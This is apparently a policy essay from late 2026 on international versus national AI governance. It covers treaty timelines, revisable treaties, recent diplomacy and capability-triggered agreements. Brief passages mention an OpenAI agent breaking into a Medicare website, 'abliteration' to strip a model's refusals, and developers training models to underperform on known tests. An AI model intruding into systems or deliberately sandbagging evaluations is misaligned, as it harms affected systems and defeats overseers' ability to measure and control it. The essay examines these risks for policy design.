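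Other writers want domestic rules partly to prepare for international ones. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) predicts that any opportunities for international cooperation will be brief. It argues that the United States is most likely to seize them if it already has practices that demonstrably work, and it would design those practices so that other countries could easily adopt them. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) makes domestic regulation the first of four steps, followed by an international AI agency, an agreement on secure chips and an American-led partnership to build frontier AI. Brookings' *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance* calls for an American law but says that any set of rules should aim to be international. None of these proposals requires governments to finish domestic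 regulation before starting international talks.

In *Network architecture for global AI policy*, Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2025) call efforts to consolidate global AI governance premature because AI is developing rapidly, and they doubt that one central body could keep up. They would rather expand the existing mix of standards organisations, safety institutes and intergovernmental groups, which they compare to the internet, where data can take another route if one connection fails. Some of these bodies would duplicate each other's work, but governments could see which efforts worked.

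This is a better argument against a single world AI agency than against treaties. Kerry and colleagues count a binding Council of Europe convention among the existing efforts, and write that no broad consensus on military AI is possible unless the United States and China agree first. A narrow treaty between those two countries would fit into such a network.

McBride and Thierer object that AI safety treaties would in practice bind only the United States and other countries that keep their word. They write that illiberal states break their commitments when they feel threatened. To check an AI treaty, inspectors would probably need extensive access to models, data and code, which governments and companies would refuse. McBride and Thierer still think dialogue between countries is wise.

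The physicist Steven Koonin (2026) reaches a similar conclusion in *Regulating AI Development*. He thinks governments can regulate the use of AI within their countries but cannot limit frontier development. He argues that a data centre training a model looks from outside like one forecasting the weather, and that democracies would comply openly with a treaty while authoritarian states could choose whether to comply.

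Koonin overstates the problem when he says that "a credit card and a cloud account will suffice" to build a dangerous system. That may be true of small models, but companies train frontier models on specialised chips in very large data centres, which are easier to find. He also concedes that domestic oversight cannot constrain AI development worldwide, so his argument gives no reason to think that national rules could achieve what a treaty would. Niall Ferguson, a historian writing in the same series of papers, responds to the danger by calling instead for a détente between the United States and China based on AI arms control.

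If McBride, Thierer and Koonin are right that rivals will always cheat undetected, a treaty limiting frontier development is a bad idea at any time. Calling it "premature" would then be wrong, because waiting would not improve the treaty unless verification also improved.

In *The Early Death of International AI Governance*, Leicht doubts that governments can agree before a crisis, however good the proposal. The United States can regulate its own companies and needs little from other countries. China and the United States both increasingly guard their models as strategic assets, which makes verification politically difficult. Other countries have little leverage and often know less about AI than the governments they hope to constrain.

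Leicht's second reason is that AI changes faster than governments can negotiate treaties. Governments keep changing their minds about what is important in AI, and each change can undo a compromise. The EU's AI Act began as technical regulation of a consumer market. When AI became a political issue, heads of government took over decisions from ministry experts, reopened compromises and almost abandoned the law. A treaty negotiation that started out being about deepfakes and ended up being about military advantage would probably go worse.

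Leicht expects governments to make narrow deals under pressure. Britain agreed to the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 when it could no longer afford to race the United States in building warships. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran dealt with one danger from one country, and China and Russia both supported it, though it did not last. Leicht warns that rushed diplomacy can go badly wrong, as he thinks it did at Versailles in 1919. He therefore wants experts to prepare short proposals that leaders could adopt at a late-night summit.

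The London think tank Chatham House also thinks a durable system may emerge only after a crisis, "when the political costs of inaction clearly exceed the costs of coordination". It blames the delay on rivalry between the United States and China, weak international institutions, and companies that know far more than their regulators. Governments also disagree about basic facts, which makes it harder to settle whether a country has broken an agreement.

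These are forecasts that early agreement will fail, but they do not show that it would be undesirable. Leicht and Chatham House expect the chance of agreement to be low now and higher after a crisis, but that crisis may be the harm the treaty should have prevented. Governments have sometimes agreed to restrict a weapon in advance, as in 1995, when they banned lasers designed to blind people before any army had used them widely. Those lasers were far less valuable to their owners than frontier AI is, so the precedent is encouraging mainly for narrow bans.

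Frazier (2024), in *Prioritizing International AI Research, Not Regulations*, comes closest to arguing that governments have time to learn. He wants international research to come before international regulation, so that policy debates rest on the technology rather than on abstract political arguments. This order is safe only if the research produces results before serious cross-border harm occurs.

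Slow progress therefore plays a much smaller part in the case against early treaties than premise 6 suggests. Frazier's argument depends on it, and Schaake's order is safest if AI develops slowly enough for parliaments to act. McBride and Thierer, Koonin and Chatham House could hold their views at any speed of progress. Kerry and colleagues and Leicht base theirs partly on fast progress.

### How long treaties take

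Governments that decide to wait also have to allow for the time negotiations take. If they need a rule by year *N*, and it takes *L* years to negotiate and bring into force, they must start by year *N* − *L*.

The Montreal Protocol was quick for a treaty that restricted a whole industry. In 1974 two chemists warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone layer. The United States banned them in most spray cans in 1978, so national law came first in this case. UN negotiations began in 1982 and produced a framework convention in 1985 and the protocol in 1987. It took effect in January 1989, seven years after the talks began and 15 years after the warning. Governments signed it before scientists had confirmed that CFCs caused the hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. It helped that only a few companies made most of the world's CFCs and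 that the largest expected to sell substitutes.

Talks on cyberattacks took much longer and produced less. The UN began discussing cybersecurity as a matter of international security in 1998. According to Stanford's Freeman Spogli Institute, governments took until 2015 to establish that international law, including the law of war, covers cyberspace. Meanwhile, attackers hit power grids and nuclear facilities, mostly without punishment. The next round of talks failed in 2017, and the process then split in two because the United States wanted a small group of experts and Russia wanted all UN members to take part. A South Korean diplomat who attended in 2021 and 2022 found that many delegates cared more about opposing their rivals' proposals than about finding common ground.

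Autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action, are the closest case to AI. Diplomats first discussed them in 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts particular weapons through separate protocols. *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) reports that seven countries wanted 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027. A Peruvian ambassador then proposed a slower timetable, with 15 days each in 2027 and 2028. On 29 October 2026, 163 countries voted for a UN resolution calling for negotiations.

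Three weeks later the CCW's members met in Geneva. Most wanted a binding treaty, but The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) reports that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding commitments. The CCW works by consensus, so any one of its 128 members can block a proposal. After some delegations objected to the word "negotiate", the members settled on "develop", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. Government experts have until 2028 to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding.

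Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) reports that the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement" and said a binding instrument was still possible. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity. Both reactions are reasonable, because the talks finally have a deadline but no agreement on the most important question. Even if the experts finish on time and recommend a binding protocol, governments will have to adopt and ratify it.

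The table applies these lead times to a rule that governments need by 2032. It adds two faster cases: the post-Chernobyl treaty on nuclear accidents and the UN regulation on vehicle cybersecurity.

| Subject | Talks began | Result | Years | Latest start for a rule needed by 2032 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early notice of nuclear accidents | 1986 | Binding treaty in force in 1986 | Under 1 | 2031 |
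| Vehicle cybersecurity | 2018 | UN regulation approved in 2020 | 2 | 2030 |
| Ozone layer | 1982 | Binding protocol in force in 1989 | 7 | 2025 |
| Autonomous weapons | 2014 | Instrument due in 2028, possibly non-binding | At least 14 | 2018 |
| State conduct in cyberspace | 1998 | Non-binding norms in 2015 | 17 | 2015 |

The subject of a treaty and the rivalry between its parties explain much of the variation. A duty to warn neighbours about an accident places little burden on a government, while a limit on weapons may take away a military advantage. The nuclear treaty's negotiators also had existing guidelines to draw on, which the International Atomic Energy Agency had issued in 1985. That supports Leicht's advice to have proposals ready before a crisis.

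An agreement to share warnings about AI incidents would probably resemble the fast cases. Negotiations on limits to frontier training would resemble the weapons talks, and if they started in January 2027 and lasted 14 years, they would end in 2041. So governments have the most reason to start early on training limits, because that agreement is the hardest to reach, and could wait longer to negotiate the easiest one, on incident warnings.

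Slow AI progress moves *N* further into the future but doesn't shorten *L*. A government that knew it wouldn't need limits until 2050 could wait. But forecasts of AI progress vary by decades, and a government that plans for the average date will be too late in about half of cases. Very fast progress would weaken the lead-time argument for a different reason, since no ordinary treaty could be ready in time and only an emergency deal might help.

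Leicht could reply that an early start is worth little if governments later discard what they agreed. His example of the AI Act supports him, though the EU eventually passed the law. Technical work is more likely than political compromises to survive a change of government or priorities. A tested way to count the chips in a data centre would be useful whether governments later wanted to limit military AI or prevent loss of control.

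Premise 6 is also less plausible if we distinguish starting talks from accepting obligations. A government that sends diplomats to a conference can still refuse to sign an agreement, so talks alone cannot make a mistaken rule binding. Talks do take up diplomats' time, and a rival may use them to delay action or learn what the other side knows, but these drawbacks are modest compared with reaching an agreement several years late.

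### Treaties that governments can revise

The fear that binding international rules would make errors permanent is reasonable. The Freeman Spogli Institute's article calls established international frameworks "next to impossible" to reform and cites the paralysed UN Security Council and World Trade Organization as examples. But treaties differ greatly in how they allow for change, and some are easier to amend than many national laws.

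In the invented example, waiting gained $5 billion when the chance of agreement stayed at 50%. If governments could instead sign now and improve the treaty after five years to prevent 80% of the harm, waiting would lose $15 billion. This is because the better rules would arrive at the same time either way, and the early treaty would already have prevented some harm.

Countries can allow for change by signing a framework convention first and adding protocols as knowledge improves. The 1985 ozone convention required countries to cooperate on research but did not limit any chemical, and a protocol added limits two years later. An AI framework might begin with common definitions and a duty to exchange information.

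However, countries can adopt a framework convention and then add few binding rules to it. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) is a framework of this kind, and 12 years of discussion have not yet produced a protocol on autonomous weapons. A protocol also binds only the countries that accept it. The United States, for example, joined the climate convention but never ratified the Kyoto Protocol.

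The Montreal Protocol lets its members tighten existing limits without a new round of ratifications. If members cannot reach consensus on an adjustment, they can adopt it by a two-thirds majority that includes majorities of both developing and industrialised countries. The new limit binds all members, even those that voted against it. The original protocol required industrialised countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by the late 1990s. In 1990 the members decided to end that use by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the date to 1996.

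An AI treaty could adjust computing thresholds or reporting deadlines in the same way, and these numbers are the parts of an AI rule most likely to become outdated. But this procedure would not let members add a new kind of obligation. Under the Montreal Protocol, an amendment that restricts new chemicals binds only the members that ratify it. Members agreed in 2016 to reduce hydrofluorocarbons, gases that had replaced CFCs but warm the climate, and the United States did not ratify that amendment until 2022.

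Shipping treaties count a government as accepting a technical amendment unless it objects. Under the 1960 convention on safety at sea, amendments needed explicit acceptance by two thirds of the members, and a series of them never took effect because too few governments responded. Under the 1974 version, technical amendments take effect on a fixed date unless more than a third of the members, or members with at least half of the world's merchant tonnage, object.

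This procedure works when governments are slow or uninterested, but not when they are opposed. In October 2025, members of the International Maritime Organization were due to vote on charges for ships' greenhouse gas emissions, which would have taken effect this way. They postponed the vote for a year after strong American opposition. Individual members can also usually opt out of a technical amendment, and a country with many AI developers might do so.

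Governments can also agree that a treaty will expire unless they renew it. They agreed to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty for 25 years, then extended it indefinitely in 1995. An expiry date makes it less risky to sign rules based on poor information, but it can end a useful treaty when relations are bad. New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026 without a replacement.

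These revisable designs all answer the objection that early errors would be permanent, but they make agreement somewhat less likely. The more easily a majority can change a treaty, the more a powerful country has to fear being outvoted, and the less likely it is to join. American politicians who dislike AI treaties are unlikely to prefer one that other countries could tighten against their wishes. Letting each country opt out of changes makes joining safer but weakens the revised rules.

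### Diplomacy in December 2026

Governments have started many international processes on AI, but few create legal duties. The main exception is the Council of Europe's *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law*, which opened for signature in September 2024. The Council is separate from the EU and has 46 members, but countries outside Europe can also join the convention. The United States signed it under President Biden, but a signature alone does not make a country a party.

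The convention requires governments to take "appropriate legislative, administrative or other measures". McBride and Thierer complain that such commitments are vague. Vague duties are unlikely to lock in technical errors, so the convention largely avoids the danger in premise 6. But it does little about the dangers that most need an agreement, because it leaves governments considerable freedom in how they deal with private companies and excludes national defence.

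The other broad agreements are voluntary. The United States and China both endorsed the declaration of the AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026, but it created no enforceable obligations, and neither did the joint statement that 20 countries issued in September. Rivals more readily sign an agreement that requires little of them, so the number of signatories is a poor measure of progress.

The UN set up two bodies in 2025, an independent scientific panel on AI and a regular dialogue on AI governance, with meetings planned for Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027. The panel can assess evidence but cannot make rules. This fits Frazier's order of research before regulation, and shared findings could reduce the disagreement about basic facts that worries Chatham House. But Chatham House notes that the UN cannot override its members and may end up with only what the least willing will accept.

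China has begun to build its own organisation. In July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to found the World AI Cooperation Organization, according to the Greek technology site Infocom. The founders include Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan, Kazakhstan and Laos. The organisation will be based in Shanghai and aims to keep AI beneficial, safe and fair. A day after the signing, President Xi Jinping offered developing countries 5,000 places in AI training courses and seminars.

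The agreement binds its members to an institution, but its stated aims contain no limits on frontier models. Founding the institution may also make a worldwide agreement harder to reach. Leicht argues that the United States would not join a process led by China, and that other governments would hesitate to do so for fear of losing access to American chips and models. If two groups of countries develop separate definitions and procedures, each may be reluctant to give up its own, a problem that *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* predicted for national policies.

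The United States and China have also begun to talk directly. After a summit between Trump and Xi in September 2026, the American government announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which China calls the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", Axios reported. The incident channel is a small step, but it resembles the duty to warn that governments quickly agreed to after Chernobyl. It also shows that the two governments will discuss at least some dangers before a catastrophe, which counts slightly against the view that only a crisis can bring them together.

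Britain chairs the G20 in 2027 and could use its year to build on these talks, because the group includes the United States, China, India and the EU. The G20 cannot pass binding rules, but its members could ask officials to draft common definitions or a framework convention, which no country would have to sign. If governments began such talks in 2027 and moved as fast as they did on the ozone layer, a binding agreement would take effect in 2034.

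## Which problems national rules can solve and which need agreement between states

A binding agreement that takes effect in 2034 would come too late for some AI problems, and others don't need one at all. Governments can sort the problems by asking four questions about each:

- Does the harm stay in the country whose rules allowed it?
- Can people reverse it?
- Will they see it early?
- Can one state reach whoever is responsible?

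If every answer is yes, a country can regulate alone and correct its mistakes as it goes. Irreversible or hidden harm is a reason to regulate early, but a national law may be enough. Other states have to be involved when the harm falls abroad, because a government that considers only harm to its own residents has little motive to prevent it. They must also be involved when the developer has no staff, assets or customers in the country that wants to regulate it.

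### Six problems

| Problem | Harm stays at home? | Reversible? | Seen early? | One state can reach the actor? | Lowest level of rule that could work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased hiring software | Yes | Mostly | Only with audits | Yes, through the employer | Local or national law |
| Self-driving cars | Yes | Not for victims, but a regulator can stop the cars | Yes | Yes | Local or national law |
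| Orders for synthetic DNA | No | No | Probably not | Only suppliers on its territory | National laws that follow a common standard |
| Open weights with strong cyber capability | No | No | Only if testers examine the model before release | Only the developer's state, before release | Agreement among states whose developers could release such a model |
| Agents that act on foreign systems | No | Often | Often not | The developer's state can, but the victim's usually can't | Law in the developer's country and an agreement to warn foreign victims |
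| Undisclosed training of a frontier model abroad | No | Perhaps not | No | Only the host state | Binding agreement with inspections |

Kerry and colleagues expect the response to problems such as bias to come largely from national governments. For hiring software, even a city may be able to act, because the employer and most applicants are nearby. Since 2023, New York City has required employers that use such software to publish a yearly bias audit. Bias is still hard to detect, because rejected applicants can't see how the software treated everyone else. Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers in the city and found only 18 published audits. The law leaves employers to judge whether it covers their software, so some of those without a published audit may not have broken it. A clearer law and more inspectors might solve this problem, but a treaty would not.

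Crashes by self-driving cars are easy to see, and a local regulator can take the cars off the road. But a manufacturer can change the software in every car overnight, so the cars on the road may differ from the one the regulator approved. A country can require notice of such changes without an international agreement, though crash data from other countries would help it judge the changes.

Laboratories order synthetic DNA from companies that make it to specification. To screen an order, a supplier compares the sequence with those of dangerous pathogens and checks who the customer is. Some suppliers have screened orders voluntarily since 2009. A national law can require all domestic suppliers to screen orders, but an attacker can order from a country without such a law, and a pathogen could then spread anywhere. This is a weakest-link problem in Barrett's sense, so the same minimum standard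 has to apply wherever suppliers operate. A laboratory with its own DNA-printing machine could still avoid the suppliers, unless the standard also covered the machines.

A national law that requires testing before a model's weights are openly released protects people only until a similar open model appears abroad. Kerry and colleagues cite DeepSeek R1 as an example of China's success with open models, so an agreement without China would leave out a major source of these models.

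On 9 November 2026, nine governments and nine companies signed the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026). In it, developers acknowledge the risk of "abliteration", a way of editing a model so that it stops refusing harmful requests. They also want to preserve the benefits of open weights, and they set no limit on what anyone may release. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* that China, the United States, Google and Meta did not sign.

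When OpenAI's agent broke into the Medicare website, American law could have required the company to contain and monitor the agent, while Australia mainly needed a prompt warning. Two countries can agree on such warnings without a global treaty, but a developer can't warn anyone about a break-in it hasn't noticed. Between rivals, a late warning could be dangerous. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the researcher Christopher LaRoche imagines agents getting into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure. He says it is unclear how either government would assure the other that this was not a deliberate attack.

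National law is weakest against a training run that another country hides. The United States can make such runs more expensive by restricting chips, and CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reports new American curbs in November. But restricting chips does not reveal what a foreign laboratory does with the ones it already has. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) describes increasingly intrusive checks, from self-reporting, through monitoring of countries' regulations, to inspections of large data centres. A government that wants to hide a training run will not report it, so only inspections would help. If Koonin is right that training looks like weather forecasting from outside, inspectors would also need to get inside the data centre. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* suggests that states might admit international auditors to their data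 centres, but only "in time".

### Between national law and a global treaty

Several of these problems need some agreement between states but not a treaty that includes every country. Under mutual recognition, a regulator accepts tests that an approved body has done abroad, so a company has to pass them only once. Much of the world already does this for cars under a 1958 UN agreement, whose members accept one another's approvals of vehicles and parts under the UN rules they have adopted. The United States has not joined.

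Governments are still preparing to accept each other's AI tests. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) notes that international networks for accrediting test laboratories exist but must be extended to AI. In October 2026, Britain and Canada renewed a partnership to develop compatible standards that would allow recognition of AI security practices, according to The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain* (2026). The partnership commits the two governments to work on standards but does not yet oblige either to accept the other's tests.

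Recognizing another country's test results only makes sense if both countries' tests measure the same thing. Suppose a model succeeds at a simulated cyberattack in 30% of attempts. It will probably fail in a country that allows a single attempt, but it has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in a country that allows ten. If the second country counts any success, the two would probably report opposite results for the same model. Countries would also have to agree on which models need testing. Of the jurisdictions in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, only the EU and South Korea use a numerical trigger to decide this.

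National AI safety institutes formed a network in November 2024, partly to make their tests comparable. Its members are the institutes of Australia, Britain, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. In their first joint exercise, the institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1 and found that even minor differences in method can affect the results, according to *UK, US, EU Authorities Gather in San Francisco to Discuss AI Safety* (Jackson, 2024).

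In December 2025, the members removed "safety" from the network's name and made measurement the focus of its work, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. In 2026 they completed their first guidance for independent evaluators. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) explains that the guidance covers the choice of tests, the settings, the scoring and ways to draw out a model's full ability. The members will turn to tests of agents next. The guidance is not binding and China is not a member, but a later agreement, binding or not, could use the methods.

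Shared incident reporting requires even less of governments, since one can warn another without changing its own rules on AI. The signatories in Paris promised to share information and saw value in classifying incidents the same way, but agreed only to explore whether they needed a mechanism for cooperation. The American and Chinese channel for incidents was also not yet operational days before the two presidents met in Shenzhen in November, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). ("SI", short for super intelligence, is the Trump administration's term for AI.) Officials were relying mostly on direct contact with each other. After the meeting, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military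 AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). That principle is useful, but it doesn't specify when either government should warn the other.

Willing states can also form a club. Kerry and colleagues expect the deepest cooperation among countries that already share economic and security interests. The American-led Pax Silica is one such club. In mid-November 2026, the United States and nine partners, including Britain, Japan, India and the United Arab Emirates, signed a declaration on protecting the supply chains behind AI. VOA reports that they will cooperate against the theft and smuggling of sensitive AI technology. This could make it harder for outsiders to train models in secret, but the declaration's framework covers supply chains and infrastructure, not how members test their own models. China's foreign ministry responded that it opposed closed, exclusive groupings.

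Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, propose a way for a club to influence countries outside it. A few states would found an International AI Organization and agree on minimum standards. The organisation would certify countries, not companies, after checking that they had rules meeting the standards and enforced them. Members would ban imports of goods that incorporate AI from uncertified countries, and could also stop exporting specialised chips to them. A government outside the club would then have to weigh stricter rules against the trade it was losing. In *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, Trager, Kreps and Harack add that the scheme could start with a few major players. It would exclude military and intelligence systems.

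American aviation regulators already use market access in a similar way. In 2021 they decided that Mexico's aviation authority did not meet international standards and barred Mexican airlines from starting new services to the United States. Mexico changed its law and regained its rating in 2023. But an aircraft is easier to check than the AI behind a product. A customs officer can't tell whether an engineer used an uncertified model to design a pump. The threat of exclusion would work better on a small exporting country than on China or the United States, whose goods the members would struggle to do without.

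The nearest official step by late 2026 was the "Call for Control of Frontier AI Models", which Finland and Norway launched in September. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) reports that 22 leaders asked UN members to explore an institution that could set standards and enable verification. The Call is not binding, and governments would still have to negotiate what the institution could do.

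### Conditional agreements

Governments that won't limit AI now may still be able to make a conditional agreement, which sets out in advance how they will respond if AI reaches a stated capability or a stated incident occurs. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) recommends such a treaty. At the Seoul summit in 2024, governments accepted a role in identifying the thresholds at which frontier AI would pose severe risks without safeguards, according to CFG's *AI risk thresholds policy recommendations for the AI Action Summit*. The Call for Control proposes an institution that would bring states together when a model crossed such a threshold, but it does not name any thresholds.

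*Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) reports that, after a two-day workshop, 20 experts from universities, companies, civil society and government agreed on two thresholds for AI that carries out AI research. Governments would probably take longer to agree, because their own companies would have to comply.

Suppose the states with frontier developers wanted a trigger for cyberattacks. Two national institutes would each test a model on a simulated company network with active defenders, and the trigger would be success in at least 40% of attempts at both institutes. The developer's government would then have to do three things:

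- warn the other parties within 72 hours;
- stop the developer from releasing the weights for six months;
- make sure that hospitals and power companies could use the model to look for flaws in their own systems.

Chance alone could make the result wrong. With ten attempts, an institute has a 17% chance of missing a model that succeeds half the time and a 35% chance of flagging one that succeeds only 30% of the time. Because both institutes must measure a success rate of at least 40% to flag a model, the chance of a false alarm falls to 12%, but the chance of missing the more dangerous model rises to 31%. With 100 attempts, each institute's chance of either error is about 2%, but the tests take ten times as much work.

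More attempts would not help if the tests understated what the model can do. Testers may give it poor tools or too little time, and a developer that wants to avoid the trigger could train it to do badly on a known test. A developer could also keep its best model in-house and never submit it, so the agreement would have to cover internal models. Secrecy makes these problems harder to check. According to AISI, Canada's institute argues that evaluators should publish as much as they can but withhold sensitive details of cyber tests. A rival government might then have to accept a result it could not fully examine.

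Governments may find such a promise easier to make than to keep. When they sign, none of them knows whose developer will cross the threshold first. Once a model has crossed it, that developer's government has to hold back its own company, perhaps while a competitor is only months behind. The government could dispute the test or claim that national security requires an exception.

A conditional clause worked in the naval treaty that Britain, France and the United States signed in London in 1936. The treaty limited the guns of new battleships to 14 inches, but the limit would rise to 16 inches if Japan had not accepted it by April 1937. Japan refused, and the United States built battleships with 16-inch guns. Everyone could see whether Japan had agreed, and the clause let governments do what they already wanted to do. The trigger in an AI agreement would be much harder to observe, and it would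 require governments to show restraint.

Governments could make restraint more likely by passing the necessary laws when they sign an agreement, so that the developer's duties begin without a new vote. They could also start by promising only to warn the other parties, which is easier to do than keeping to a six-month delay and would still give hospitals some time to prepare.

### Objections from both sides

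Writers who prefer national rules doubt that these compromises would restrain the countries that matter most. McBride and Thierer object that treaties would bind only countries that keep their word, and this applies equally to a conditional promise. Kerry and colleagues favour cooperation but warn that countries will find less common ground in larger agreements, particularly those that include both China and the United States. The Straits Times quotes Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, who considers an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". A trigger that limited frontier models would probably meet the same resistance.

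A collection of small agreements also has drawbacks. The Carnegie Endowment paper expects such a collection and identifies advantages in it, but warns of gaps, duplication and "forum shopping", in which a government unhappy with one institution turns to another or founds its own. Pax Silica and China's new organisation in Shanghai could develop in that direction. The Atlantic Council's *Want AI you can trust?* similarly complains that governments and companies each develop their own testing methods, which makes it harder to learn from one another's results.

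Supporters of stronger international rules object that most of the compromises are voluntary. Stanciuc reports that the French safety group CeSIA thinks the Paris declaration is too weak, and that the declaration contains no shared limits on risk. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, welcomed the appeals by leaders at the UN but wrote that the situation was urgent enough to need practical solutions (Aguirre (2026), in *Statement*). Trager, Kreps and Harack argue that national and regional rules alone will not be enough, because many of AI's harms and supply chains cross borders.

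The lack of penalties in voluntary agreements matters more for some problems than for others. It matters little for a common format for incident reports. A DNA supplier can save money by skipping checks, so a voluntary standard for those checks needs national laws to enforce it. A voluntary declaration offers almost no protection against secret training, because a government willing to hide a training run can sign and do so anyway.
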